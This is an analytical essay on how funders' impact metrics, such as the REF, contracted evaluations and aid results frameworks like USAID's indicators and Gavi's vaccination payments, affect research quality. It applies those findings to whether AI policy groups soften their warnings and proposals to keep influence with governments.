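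Counting adopted recommendations can badly mislead a funder. Suppose a ministry will adopt ten policies unless somebody objects. Four would each do one unit of good and six would each do one unit of harm, so adopting all ten would do two units of net harm. A research group assesses all ten correctly and persuades the ministry to drop the harmful six. The outcome is now four units of good, an improvement of six. All of that improvement comes from dropping the harmful policies, because the ministry would have adopted the other four anyway. A rival group that endorsed all ten without reading them would do no good. But if the ministry listened only to the rival, the rival could report ten adopted recommendations, while the careful group had four.

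The careful group could also claim credit for the six rejections, because the REF's definition of impact includes preventing harm, risk or cost. But the university would need outside evidence that the research led to the rejections. This is harder to get than evidence of influence on a new law, which leaves a public record, because a minister who quietly abandons a plan is unlikely to confirm in writing which research changed her mind.

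Most research with no visible effect probably had no effect, and the argument doesn't imply otherwise. Research can also hold back a good policy. In the roads example, the new evidence makes it harder to act even if roads were the right choice. The commentary's author believes the search for impact is lowering the quality of research, but the commentary doesn't measure quality or give figures for how often research should stop a policy.

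The author also complains that blogging, tweeting and talking to journalists take time away from research, and would rather leave them to people with the right training. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this diversion of effort. The author turns down invitations to help set policy because such decisions depend on many things the author hasn't studied, but a funder who measures influence by participation in policy decisions would count these refusals as failures.

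### What academics would do without the reward

If funders stopped rewarding influence, academics would still face incentives from their universities. Smith's policy-minded interviewees complained that universities rewarded papers and grants but gave little credit for helping the government. One said that two or three years in government seemed to do nothing for an academic's career. Most of this group thought that recognizing impact would help, or at least give them fairer credit.

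They seem to have been partly right. Bandola-Gill and Smith report that universities have since added impact to their promotion criteria and hired specialists to support it. Later research, including *Telling Tales of Impact* (Smith, Bandola-Gill and colleagues, 2021), also found that impact was "not all bad news to all people". For academics who already wanted to advise a ministry, rewarding impact may only have removed a penalty for doing so.

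It is harder to tell whether the public benefited. The REF's organizers say that since 2014 universities have increasingly shown how their research helps society. But universities had a new reason to collect such evidence, so they might have shown more benefits without producing any more. The 2014 case studies included research on cot deaths and suicide, which suggests that some of the money went to very useful work. To know whether the REF caused such work, one would need to know what the same researchers would have done without it.

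Academic judgment can also go wrong, and the Brookings commentary gives a good example. In the 1970s, Armida Fernandez, who ran the newborn ward at a large public hospital in Mumbai, halved deaths there. She moved a washbasin into the ward, replaced the incubators, whose warm water bred germs, with space heaters, and had staff rub the babies with oil to keep them warm. The author thinks a clever study of financial incentives that cut deaths by 5% would be much easier to publish in a leading journal than work like hers. Researchers who write only for other researchers may therefore neglect simple work that saves more lives.

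Fast Track Impact (2019) defended the REF against Watermeyer's highly critical book, but still advised researchers to pursue impact for their own reasons rather than to satisfy the REF, their funders or their university.

### When the client chooses the question

Governments also pay researchers directly, often to find out whether a program works, and may have a stake in the answer. For *Evaluation under contract*, the LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students on a research course at the London School of Economics, surveyed British academics who had done such work since 2005. They emailed 357 academics, and 204 (57%) replied.

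The academics said whether their most recent report had broadly supported the government's policy. Their answers differed sharply depending on who had set the research questions.

| Who set the research questions | Number of reports | Supportive of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 80 | 50% |
| Government and researchers together | 44 | 57% |
| Researchers alone | 43 | 23% |

One of the academics said their team wasn't allowed to compare the government's program with a realistic control group, and thought the answer was "not worth having". Another said that civil servants had replaced the whole sample of case studies, which made it more likely to include people who agreed with the policy. A third said the department had more or less told the team at the start that the study's purpose was to show that a program was cost-effective. In each case, the researchers could report their results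 honestly and still give a misleading picture.

This is the strongest evidence here that a client can change content, but it isn't proof. Ministries may leave the questions open when they know less about a problem, and those problems may be the ones where policy is failing. Researchers who choose their own questions might also look for faults. A supportive report isn't necessarily biased, since some government policies work. Still, the gap of 27 percentage points between the first and last groups is too large to attribute to chance, and the stories suggest at least some of it came from deliberate steering.

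Pressure at the drafting stage was also common. About 52% of the academics said the client had asked for at least one change to their findings that affected how readers would interpret them or how much weight they would give them. Of the 89 who described how they responded, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% refused. About 45% of the reports that clients had tried to change supported the policy, compared with 46% of the rest. The LSE GV314 Group concluded that academics mostly resisted. Many said they accepted changes of wording but not changes that contradicted their data.

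Another possible explanation is that the editing worked quite well. Officials have little reason to edit a draft that praises their policy, so the drafts they tried to change were probably more critical to begin with, and the edits may have made them as supportive as the others. The survey can't settle this because it has no record of what the drafts said before the officials saw them. The LSE GV314 Group also warns that academics have an interest in appearing to stand up to pressure even when they don't.

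Evaluators outside Britain also report this pressure. *You Want Me to Do WHAT?* (Morris and Clark, 2013) surveyed a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, of whom 37% responded. Of these, 42% had at some point felt pressure from an important stakeholder to misrepresent their findings, and 70% of this group had felt it more than once. Usually the stakeholder wanted the results to look more favorable. Evaluators who had experienced pressure may have been more likely to reply, but even if none of the non-respondents had experienced it, the share of the full sample would be about 16%.

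The respondents thought that pressure to misrepresent results had actually led to misrepresentation in 16% of the incidents. The share of all evaluations with false results should be much lower, because the 16% covers only incidents of pressure. The figure also depends on evaluators' opinions of their own conduct. They were least satisfied when somebody had changed a report without their consent, which their own integrity could not have prevented.

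Evaluators surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland said pressure came most often from the person who had hired them. Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016), which summarizes a comparison of the four surveys, describes requests ranging from more positive wording to misinterpreting the results. It also notes that hardly anyone had asked the clients for their side. Some of what evaluators experience as pressure may be a client correcting a mistake or explaining how a program works.

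These clients wanted a favorable report and had the power to ask for one, even though they weren't paying evaluators for each citation or adopted recommendation. An AI policy organization that evaluates a ministry's program under contract could face the same pressure even if its other funders never measured its influence. Removing metrics would not help much if the client still wrote the research question.

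The LSE GV314 Group thought two things protected British academics. Bending results for a client can ruin an academic's reputation, and ministries employ research managers who stand between researchers and politicians. In LSE's *Governments lean on researchers* (2013), the group says these managers had the best relationships with researchers, while policy officials were more likely to have an agenda. Staff at an AI policy think tank may have no university career to protect and no research manager to shield them. But the philanthropies that pay for much of their work usually let them propose their own questions, and in the British survey, critical reports differed from supportive ones in that the researchers had proposed the questions themselves.

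## What do results frameworks in development aid show?

Aid agencies have tied money to measured results for longer than British universities have, and researchers have sometimes checked those results against independent data. Targets seem to have worked fairly well for vaccination, even though many governments exaggerated their figures. They worked less well for tasks like improving a city government, where an agency could meet its targets and achieve little. AI policy is more like improving a city government than vaccinating children, and it lacks the independent data that let researchers judge the vaccination programs.

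### How an aid program reports its results

In 1969, USAID, then the main American aid agency, began to require every project document to describe the project's activities, outputs, purposes and goals. Within a few years, 35 other Western government aid agencies had adopted this "logical framework", an early version of the results framework (Natsios 2010, *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*).

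Suppose USAID wanted farmers in one district to grow more food. USAID's *Selecting Performance Indicators* (2021) required staff to record a baseline for each indicator, set a target before reporting any data, and give separate figures for men and women. One possible indicator, from FANTA's *FFP Annual Monitoring Indicators Exercise*, was the number of people who received short-term training in farming or food security. The baseline might be zero and the target 2,000. If the contractor trained 2,150 people, the project would beat its target even if none of them grew more food.

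FANTA's list classed this indicator as an output, though the list also included some outcomes. But outputs are much easier to credit to a program. A project can show that it trained 40 judges, whereas a fairer court system would have many causes. According to *Standard Foreign Assistance Indicators*, a US government guide, the most detailed standard indicators mainly measured the direct outputs of American programs, and the organizations running the programs collected most of the data.

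*When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig 2018) cites a 2016 review that found USAID had about 200 standard indicators, down from 500, and many more custom ones. Honig's policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, *How Frequent Reporting of Quantitative Accountability Measures Can Undermine Bureaucratic Performance*, points out that counting trainees encourages organizers to train as many people as possible, whether or not they are the right people. *Choices, choices*, the International Growth Centre's review of Honig's book, describes a project in East Timor that counted how many agricultural trainers it had trained. The trainers kept leaving for better jobs, so farmers got no benefit, but the numbers looked good and nobody changed the project.

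The State Department and USAID's *Standard Foreign Assistance Indicators for Democracy, Human Rights and Governance* describes how officials could combine the numbers with evaluations and expert analysis from the field. Still, project staff have to explain why they missed a target, but may not have to explain why a target they met was unhelpful.

### Natsios's complaint

Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID under President George W. Bush, argues in an essay that "those programs that are most transformational are the least measurable". By transformational he means work that leaves a country with institutions it can run itself once the aid stops. An agency can count the bed nets it hands out, but it has much less control over whether a health ministry learns to run its own clinics, and it may wait years to see any change.

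He thinks the demand for numbers therefore moved money toward health. Health programs received about 6% of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 and almost 30% in 2008. Programs for the rule of law and good governance received 8% in 2009, or only 4% excluding Afghanistan and Iraq. USAID also cut back its scholarships for officials and others in poor countries, which its staff considered its most successful kind of program. It granted 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships in the 1980s and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010. If the first figure is a total for the decade, the annual number fell by less than this comparison suggests.

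Natsios's main example is PEPFAR, the American program against HIV/AIDS, which President Bush proposed in 2003 with a budget of $15 billion over five years. The program counted each person who came to a clinic for antiretroviral drugs. Many never came back, so the count exaggerated how many people were receiving continuous treatment. Field staff told him that they spent virtually all their time on forms and reports. In its first five years, the program spent little on building health systems outside South Africa, although patients would need the drugs for life.

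But Natsios also considers PEPFAR a great success as an emergency program. It mostly met its targets, and it saved lives. He objects that the targets left out something he thinks matters more in the long run, though not everybody agrees that it does. Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), which discusses the essay, quotes the economist William Easterly, who thought aid could not bring about development and should stick to particular tasks for which there was clear demand. On that view, moving money into health was an improvement.

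This is a practitioner's essay, and its author was defending an agency he used to run. It gives many examples but doesn't systematically test whether measurability caused the shift in spending. Natsios also offers a political explanation, which is that nobody in Washington lobbies against fighting disease, whereas agricultural aid upsets American farm groups and environmentalists, and governance programs threaten powerful people in recipient countries. Health might have gained just as much money even if nobody had measured results. Similarly, if AI policy funders preferred a bill on voluntary standards to a licensing law, it would be hard to tell whether they did so because it was easier to measure or because it was less controversial.

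Two of his examples also suggest that the "least measurable" programs are often those whose results take longest to appear. In late 2001, USAID's health staff told him that a new chain of clinics in Afghanistan would take six or seven years to show results. By 2008, deaths among children under five had fallen by 26%. Researchers at two American universities studied USAID's democracy programs from 1985 to 2005 and found that spending on them had made countries more democratic, partly after a delay. In both cases the effects could eventually be measured, but annual reports would not have shown most of them.

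The essay is more persuasive on why USAID measured so much. A 1993 law required all federal agencies to set measurable goals and report on them. At about the same time, the State Department was trying to absorb USAID, and the agency's head, Brian Atwood, embraced the new system partly to prove that foreign aid worked. A university research team later ranked USAID first among 24 federal agencies for compliance, but politicians kept criticizing the agency for failing to show results. A former USAID mission director estimated that reporting and budgeting took up almost eight months of each year, which left little time to design programs or check on them.

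### Programs meant to change policy

Aid programs that try to change laws and policies are the closest match to AI policy organizations. USAID supported dozens of think tanks in poor countries for many years. According to Natsios, this support was declining by 2010 because the think tanks had trouble producing measurable outcomes. The Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto's research center, which had received more than 90% of its budget from USAID between 1982 and 2002, kept its funding because Congress had reserved money for it. If Natsios is right, the pressure to measure outcomes affected which think tanks kept their funding, and support in Congress helped a think tank withstand that pressure.

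De Soto's work on property rights for poor people started debates across the developing world and led to a United Nations commission. But when researchers evaluated some of his most powerful findings in the field, the policies didn't have all the effects he had predicted, though they had some unexpected benefits. Any count of citations and briefings would have rated his center very highly without showing which of its ideas worked. Natsios distrusts such counts, but he also presents the center as a success mainly because of its influence, which suggests that funders who rely on judgment can make the same mistake.

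The US State Department's Office of Global Women's Issues (S/GWI) had an indicator for legal change, which counted the legal instruments promoting gender equality that were "drafted, proposed, or adopted" with American help. This is close to counting adopted recommendations, except that a draft nobody votes on counts as much as a law in force. On a similar indicator for AI policy, the three draft bills that the Center for AI Policy helped to edit would have counted as much as three acts of Congress. USAID helped to organize the conventions that wrote Afghanistan's constitution, which on this kind of indicator would count as one legal instrument, the same as a minor regulation.

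There is only weak evidence that such an indicator pushed a program toward small, uncontroversial changes, though it plausibly could. The closest evidence is work by Buntaine, Parks and Buch, which Honig cites as suggesting that recipient governments help choose less substantial targets that are easier to monitor. An aid agency that needs a success and a ministry that wants to avoid upheaval may therefore both be happy with a modest reform. The same could happen when an AI policy group and a friendly official decide together what to recommend.

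### Nine agencies and 9,312 projects

Honig tested a narrower claim than Natsios's. He argued that aid agencies with insecure political support manage by numbers because they need successes to report, and that this does the most harm where circumstances change unexpectedly. He gives the example of a youth training project that depends on one minister. A year into the project, a well-informed aid worker senses that the minister is about to lose his job, so she starts involving more career civil servants to keep the project going without him. She can't prove to headquarters that she is right, and if headquarters insists on evidence or holds her to the original plan, the project may collapse when the minister goes.

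His article covers 9,312 projects in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. His book draws on a larger database of more than 14,000 projects over 40 years. The index of unpredictability in the article starts in 1994, which probably explains part of the difference. The nine agencies in the article were the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the European Commission, the Global Fund, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, two German agencies, and the British and Japanese agencies. USAID was not among them. Honig used three main measures:

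- *Success* was the project's overall rating on a six-point scale. The agency's own staff, its evaluation department or outside evaluators gave the rating.
- *Autonomy* was a score from 0 to 1 for each agency, which Honig calculated from international surveys of how donors gave aid. The agencies in the article ranged from 0.56 to 0.80.
- *Unpredictability* was the country's score on an index of state fragility, which combines measures of security, government, economic development and social development.

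Projects generally did worse in more fragile countries, but how much worse varied with the agency's autonomy. For an agency with the lowest autonomy in the sample, the expected rating was more than half a point lower in a country like Nigeria than in one like Armenia. For an agency with the highest autonomy, it was only about 0.06 points lower. Half a point is a fairly large difference, since a typical project's rating was about 1.1 points from the average.

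When Honig adjusted for both each project's country and its narrow sector, the difference between the two agencies' declines shrank from about 0.49 points to about 0.26 and was only marginally significant. The main finding held in most of his other checks.

The agencies produced or commissioned the ratings themselves. The ratings averaged 4.3 out of 6, and Honig thinks they were probably too generous. Generosity alone wouldn't create his result, because he compared each agency's projects only with one another. But the result could be misleading if ratings for the more autonomous agencies were especially generous in fragile countries. He found the same pattern after controlling for who had done the evaluation, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The method also can't show that autonomous agencies did better overall, only that their ratings fell less as countries became more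 fragile.

The study's more basic limit is its sample of only nine agencies, each with a single autonomy score. If the more autonomous agencies also had better staff in fragile countries, the data couldn't distinguish the effect of staff from the effect of autonomy. Honig built the score from practices such as using the recipient government's own procurement system and paying out money predictably, so it doesn't measure reporting pressure directly. An agency that does these things probably relies less on targets, but the statistics don't show how much of the effect came from targets rather than other kinds of control.

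His case studies fill part of that gap. In the mid-2000s, USAID and DFID, then Britain's aid ministry, tried to improve local government in South Africa. USAID mostly sent trainers to hold sessions of a day or less and counted the people who attended. One person involved described this as counting "bums on seats". DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported on.

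The attendance figures for USAID's project were accurate, but there was very little evidence that the training had worked, and some of the people running it thought it was failing. DFID's project also had limited success, though staff and local officials said that its advisers had changed how some municipalities operated. The advisers' long stays might have helped under any reporting rules. But USAID probably chose short courses partly because it needed results it could count, and attendance is easier to count than an adviser's influence.

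Honig supports targets for some tasks. In his brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, he says that tight control was associated with better results for tasks such as delivering medicine or building roads. He recommends more of it there and assessment by judgment elsewhere. The International Growth Centre replies that autonomy works only if employees can be trusted to pursue the right goal. It adds that rewards sometimes help even when the real goal is hard to measure. For example, children have learned more when their teachers received incentives for turning up.

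### Paying for each vaccinated child

Targets should work best for tasks like vaccination. Gavi, an international alliance that helps poor countries vaccinate children, began in 2000. One of its programs paid governments $20 for each additional child who received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It counted these children using the governments' own records. Gavi later defended this choice, saying it had needed timely figures and had wanted to strengthen governments' data systems without creating parallel ones.

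*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared the official figures with household surveys. The study covered 193 countries, 51 of which had received the payments. The University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) gives the worldwide rates from the same study.

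| Measure | Official figures | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide coverage, 1999 | 81% | 69% |
| Worldwide coverage, 2006 | 90% | 74% |
| Additional children vaccinated, 51 paid countries | 13.9 million | 7.4 million |
| Payments to those countries | $290 million (actual) | $150 million (at $20 per child) |

If the surveys are right, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child instead of $20. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) reports that six of the 51 countries overstated their increase about fourfold and another ten more than doubled it. Twenty-three overstated it by less than that, and eight understated it.

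Surveys can also be wrong, because some parents forget which doses a child has had. Official figures can be too high if health workers vaccinate the same child twice or record an injection they didn't give. They also exceed survey figures in countries with no reward, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the money caused it. After adjusting for differences between countries and changes over time, Lim and colleagues found that the gap grew when countries received Gavi's payments, which is better evidence of an effect.

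*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2014) reached a similar conclusion for Africa. Its summary, the Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, estimates that the vaccination payments led 41 African countries to overstate their coverage to a donor by 5%. Schools also misled their own governments. When African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools for each pupil, the gap between official and surveyed enrollment grew by about 10 percentage points.

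Later evidence shows that governments' coverage figures for a vaccine can be far too high even without a bonus for that vaccine. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, compared official and survey figures for children covered between 2009 and 2013. Official coverage was typically 27 percentage points too high for the vaccine that Gavi had rewarded, and the gap was about the same for other vaccines. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because Gavi had suspended the payments in 2008. The gaps may be overstated, because Dolan and MacNeil counted only vaccinations recorded on a child's card.

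The bias also outlasted the payment program, which *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (McQueston, 2014) describes as defunct. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* found that international agencies had to cut the poorest countries' estimates by an average of six percentage points in 2017, compared with less than one point in 1999. Nobody seems to know why, though the agencies may simply have become stricter.

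Despite all this, many more children got vaccinated. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* (Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon, 2019) compared 51 countries eligible for Gavi's support with 37 somewhat richer ones that were not, from 1995 to 2016. Before Gavi began, vaccination rates in the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards, coverage with the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose by 12 percentage points more in the eligible countries, and measles coverage by almost 9.

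Jaupart and colleagues knew about the over-reporting, so they repeated the analysis with household surveys. The gain for the first vaccine fell to about 8 points (uncertainty range 2 to 14), and the gain for measles rose to 11. They also estimated that Gavi prevented about 12 deaths of children under five for every 1,000 births. An earlier study of countries close to the income limit for Gavi's support had found mostly insignificant effects, but Jaupart and colleagues think it included too few countries to detect a real effect.

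These gains show that a program can reward a measure, receive badly inflated reports and still do a lot of good. They aren't evidence that the $20 payments worked, because Gavi also supplied vaccines and helped to run health systems. Goodhart's law describes the damage to Gavi's figures quite well, but there is little sign of the harm to the work itself that Campbell warned about.

### How far AI policy resembles aid

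Unlike Gavi's figures, those of the South African training project were accurate, but the activity they counted did little good. Better auditing, which would have saved Gavi money, would not have helped the South African municipalities. An AI policy organization is more likely to have the South African project's problem, since every briefing it reports may have taken place even if the policy it proposes is bad.

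The usefulness of a count depends on how closely the best available number tracks the project's goal, which Honig's book calls external verifiability. Vaccination counts track their goal closely because medical research had already shown that the vaccines prevent disease, so a funder who knows that a child received three doses has most of the information it needs. When a legislature adopts a recommendation, the funder still has to find out whether the recommendation was good. AI policy is like governance programs in this respect, so the aid evidence suggests being careful with targets.

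Unpredictability is a less exact match, because Honig measured the fragility of poor countries, and most of the AI policy organizations work in Washington, London or Brussels, where governments are fairly stable. The reason behind his finding may still apply, because AI and the politics around it change quickly. The group in the first section, for example, had promised a funder that two legislatures would adopt a reporting duty by 2028. If a new kind of model made some other rule much more urgent in 2027, the group would have to choose between meeting its target and following its best judgment. People who spend their days talking to legislative staff will also know things they can't document, such as which official is about to leave.

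The pressure to report is much weaker in AI policy. USAID depended on a Congress that many of its staff regarded as hostile, and in Honig's interviews about South Africa, "Congress" came up thirteen times and "Parliament" once. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, has no reporting requirements of its own. The aid evidence is therefore more useful as a warning about what strict frameworks might do than as a description of how AI funders behave now. It applies more directly to an AI policy organization whose government contract sets indicators and annual targets. A small group with a one-year grant may also feel insecure enough to avoid risks, even without targets.

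Aid and AI policy work also differ in their beneficiaries. Researchers can ask parents whether their children were vaccinated. In South Africa, municipal staff could say whether an adviser had helped them, though the project was meant to improve services for residents. AI policy advice is supposed to benefit the public, including people who would otherwise be harmed by an accident that may never occur. Those people can't report that a rule protected them, so a funder is more likely to hear from the officials who received the advice. Natsios complains that USAID came to serve auditors and budget officials in Washington instead of poor people. An AI policy group could similarly end up working for the officials who supply its evidence of influence.

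The most serious problem with the comparison is that AI policy has no equivalent of a coverage survey. Researchers know that governments exaggerated vaccination figures only because independent surveyors asked households. A survey of officials could reveal whether an AI policy group had inflated its influence, but not whether its advice was correct. When the advice concerns a rare catastrophe, that may never become clear. We can therefore learn from the aid studies how people respond to targets, but not how large the error would be in AI policy.

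Donors may be losing some of their means of checking the results that aid programs report. The US government cancelled most of USAID's programs in 2025 and transferred the rest to the State Department that July. Early that year it also stopped paying for the Demographic and Health Surveys, the household surveys that Jaupart and colleagues had used to test Gavi's figures, although the Gates Foundation later paid for some of them to continue. The State Department shared the standard indicators with USAID, so they could outlast USAID, which used them most. If they do, and the surveys shrink, donors will still receive figures on people trained and children vaccinated but will be less likely to find out when the figures are wrong.

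## Do AI policy groups soften their proposals to stay influential with governments?

Some people who work on AI policy tell officials less about the dangers of AI than they believe, and a few have described doing something like this. Nobody has shown that funders' interest in influence is the reason. A group can soften its warning, for example by talking about fraud when it is worried about extinction, or soften its proposal, for example by asking for safety reports when it wants a ban. Some groups soften only one of the two.

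### The charge

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, made the charge in *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023). They had talked to many people in AI safety, business and politics about stopping progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Leahy and Alfour thought too many of these people reasoned that a halt would be best, but that governments wouldn't agree to one and asking for it would make officials take a group's smaller requests less seriously. These people concluded that it was better to make the smaller requests and keep quiet about the halt, without lying outright.

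Leahy and Alfour called this lying for personal gain, in this case influence. They also argued that it hurts people who speak openly, because when respected experts praise a compromise and keep their real opinion to themselves, officials will conclude that hardly anyone wants a halt. They said people had often told them they held a minority view. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies set their own safety conditions for building more capable models. Many people in AI safety had endorsed these policies much more loudly than they had called for a halt.

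The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, made a similar complaint in its 2025 piece *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. In it, Nate Soares wrote that many people in AI policy were "far too cowardly" in what they said. He described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

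Soares had also argued with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. He wanted the bill to mention extinction explicitly and include real enforcement powers. The final version more or less required companies to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. His friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary business regulation, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would be unlikely to ask for an annual report. He admits that the veto fits both views.

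Some of what MIRI sees as timidity may be disagreement. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers several paths that governments could take, and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except building the ability to halt AI development and then using it. By that standard, almost every AI policy organization asks for too little. But a group softens its proposal only if it asks for less than its own staff think necessary. Replies to Leahy and Alfour included the view that well-designed scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5%. Someone who believes that isn't softening their proposal when they ask for such policies.

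### What people admit about themselves

Most of the accusations rest on private conversations with unnamed people, so readers can't tell how many groups they apply to. First-hand accounts are rarer but more useful.

In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026), Alfour accuses think tanks of almost never talking plainly to policymakers about extinction. He devised the strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent superintelligence. He says ControlAI began with short campaigns on the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise". These campaigns mentioned extinction along with many other things. ControlAI then raised enough money for a long campaign on superintelligence. While Alfour was fundraising, people often asked him why they shouldn't support some "less problematic" project instead.

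This is the closest thing to an admission that the need for money changed what an AI policy group worked on. But Alfour doesn't say that any donor counted meetings or citations, and donors may simply have preferred the other topics. ControlAI's written proposals were still strong in this period. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide cap on computing power for AI and a multinational consortium to develop advanced AI under democratic oversight, and argued that voluntary promises from companies would be inadequate. The group seems to have changed its campaigns to suit its finances while continuing to publish what it believed.

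The Center for AI Policy did not ask for a pause because of how congressional staff reacted to the idea. Its director, Green-Lowe, later suggested that researchers seeking public grants for AI safety explain their work to policymakers mostly in terms of reliability and interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and leave out superintelligence. The proposal would stay the same, but the official might not learn why the researchers thought it mattered.

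One person who replied to Soares regretted having been too cautious about their own views, partly on other people's advice. Another doubted that the problem was common. Both, like Green-Lowe, were concerned with how an audience would react, and neither mentioned a funder's reporting requirements.

### Why a modest proposal can be honest

The most popular reply to Leahy and Alfour used the minimum wage as an example. Someone who wants $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. That is dishonest only if they mislead people elsewhere about wanting $20. By the same reasoning, a think tank can propose incident reporting and admit, if asked, that it would prefer a licensing law.

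Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, gives a fuller defence. Jess Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and was writing after US Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. She recommends three kinds of work:

- Groups can try to make officials or the public care more about AI safety.
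- They can look for policies that reduce the risk and also serve something the government already wants. A public institute that tests AI models, for example, can warn of dangers and also help a ministry spot useful technology.
- They can draft rules that no government would pass today, so that the rules are ready if an accident or a startling new capability changes the politics.

She insists that the other benefits must be real, and that groups shouldn't introduce safety measures under false pretences. She also doubts that one organization could do all of this, and wants different groups to coordinate. If they do, a modest report from one think tank is weak evidence of whether the field as a whole is being candid.

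Events in 2026 support her advice about preparing early. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the White House, after months of dismissing such concerns, ordered a voluntary testing program for advanced models. Senior officials even considered mandatory licensing. In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a related model, Fable 5, because no law existed for the purpose. By contrast, a draft federal bill that month drew on an existing law, copying some provisions almost word for word from SB 53, a modest California law that followed the veto of SB 1047. The bill also added audits and federal powers to write detailed rules.

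A small step had therefore become the basis for a larger one. But Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, also shows how little a small step can achieve by itself. SB 53 requires companies to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, and Elon Musk's xAI complied by publishing only a brief, general description of its approach.

A related defence is that a group has to earn credibility before officials will listen to anything alarming. This is plausible, but credibility gained by talking about smaller dangers may not carry over to larger ones. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of a think tank argues that Fable 5 briefly got policymakers' attention, but that they were still worried about the wrong risks. The author admits to a conflict of interest, since the think tank does the kind of work the post recommends. Still, preparing for a political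 opening won't help much if officials don't understand the problem when the opening comes.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has tested the belief that lawmakers won't listen to talk of extinction. In December 2024 it began emailing British lawmakers unsolicited offers to brief them on superintelligence. According to Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026), ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026, and about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign.

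*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, is the most detailed assessment. They disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff. They report that 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three were in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the two houses, and the rest were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did the work. The yearly rates below are each total divided by the length of the campaign.

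| Campaign | Aim | Lawmakers | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI was quick, though not the quickest. Its speed is more impressive given that it had no contacts in Parliament and was raising a subject most lawmakers knew nothing about. The Big Ask, by contrast, had a coalition of more than 100 organizations and campaigned on climate change, which was already familiar.

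The rate of about one in two overstates how persuasive the briefings would be to lawmakers in general. The 125 signatories were about 9% of the lawmakers in these legislatures, which implies a total of about 1,400. Even if every meeting was with a different lawmaker, only about one in nine had met ControlAI. Lawmakers who accept an invitation to discuss AI and extinction are probably easier to convince than those who ignore it.

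Although ControlAI is the group most critical of softening, its statement also asks for less than it wants. The statement bluntly mentions the risk of extinction and calls superintelligence a threat to national and global security. But it makes the fairly modest request that the UK keep an existing promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI wants a worldwide ban, and says so openly when it describes its work with the US Congress. A British lawmaker could sign the statement without supporting a ban. In a reply to critics, Alfour said he wanted a sequence of public political actions that gradually become harder and more important, which is fairly close to what Whittlestone recommends.

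One critic of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories at the time. He looked up what five of them had said about AI and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. Other lawmakers have gone further. In March 2026 a cross-party group proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centers in an emergency. Eleven members co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May.

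These results are good evidence that a group can talk about extinction and still get meetings with members of parliament. They are weaker evidence about ministers, who have more power and whose goodwill may be easier to lose. lgonza counted about one ministerial meeting for ControlAI between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters.

ControlAI carefully counts its briefings and signatures and uses the totals to ask donors for more money, but this hasn't stopped it from talking about extinction. The counting may have more effect on what it asks people to sign, since fewer people would probably sign a demand for a ban.

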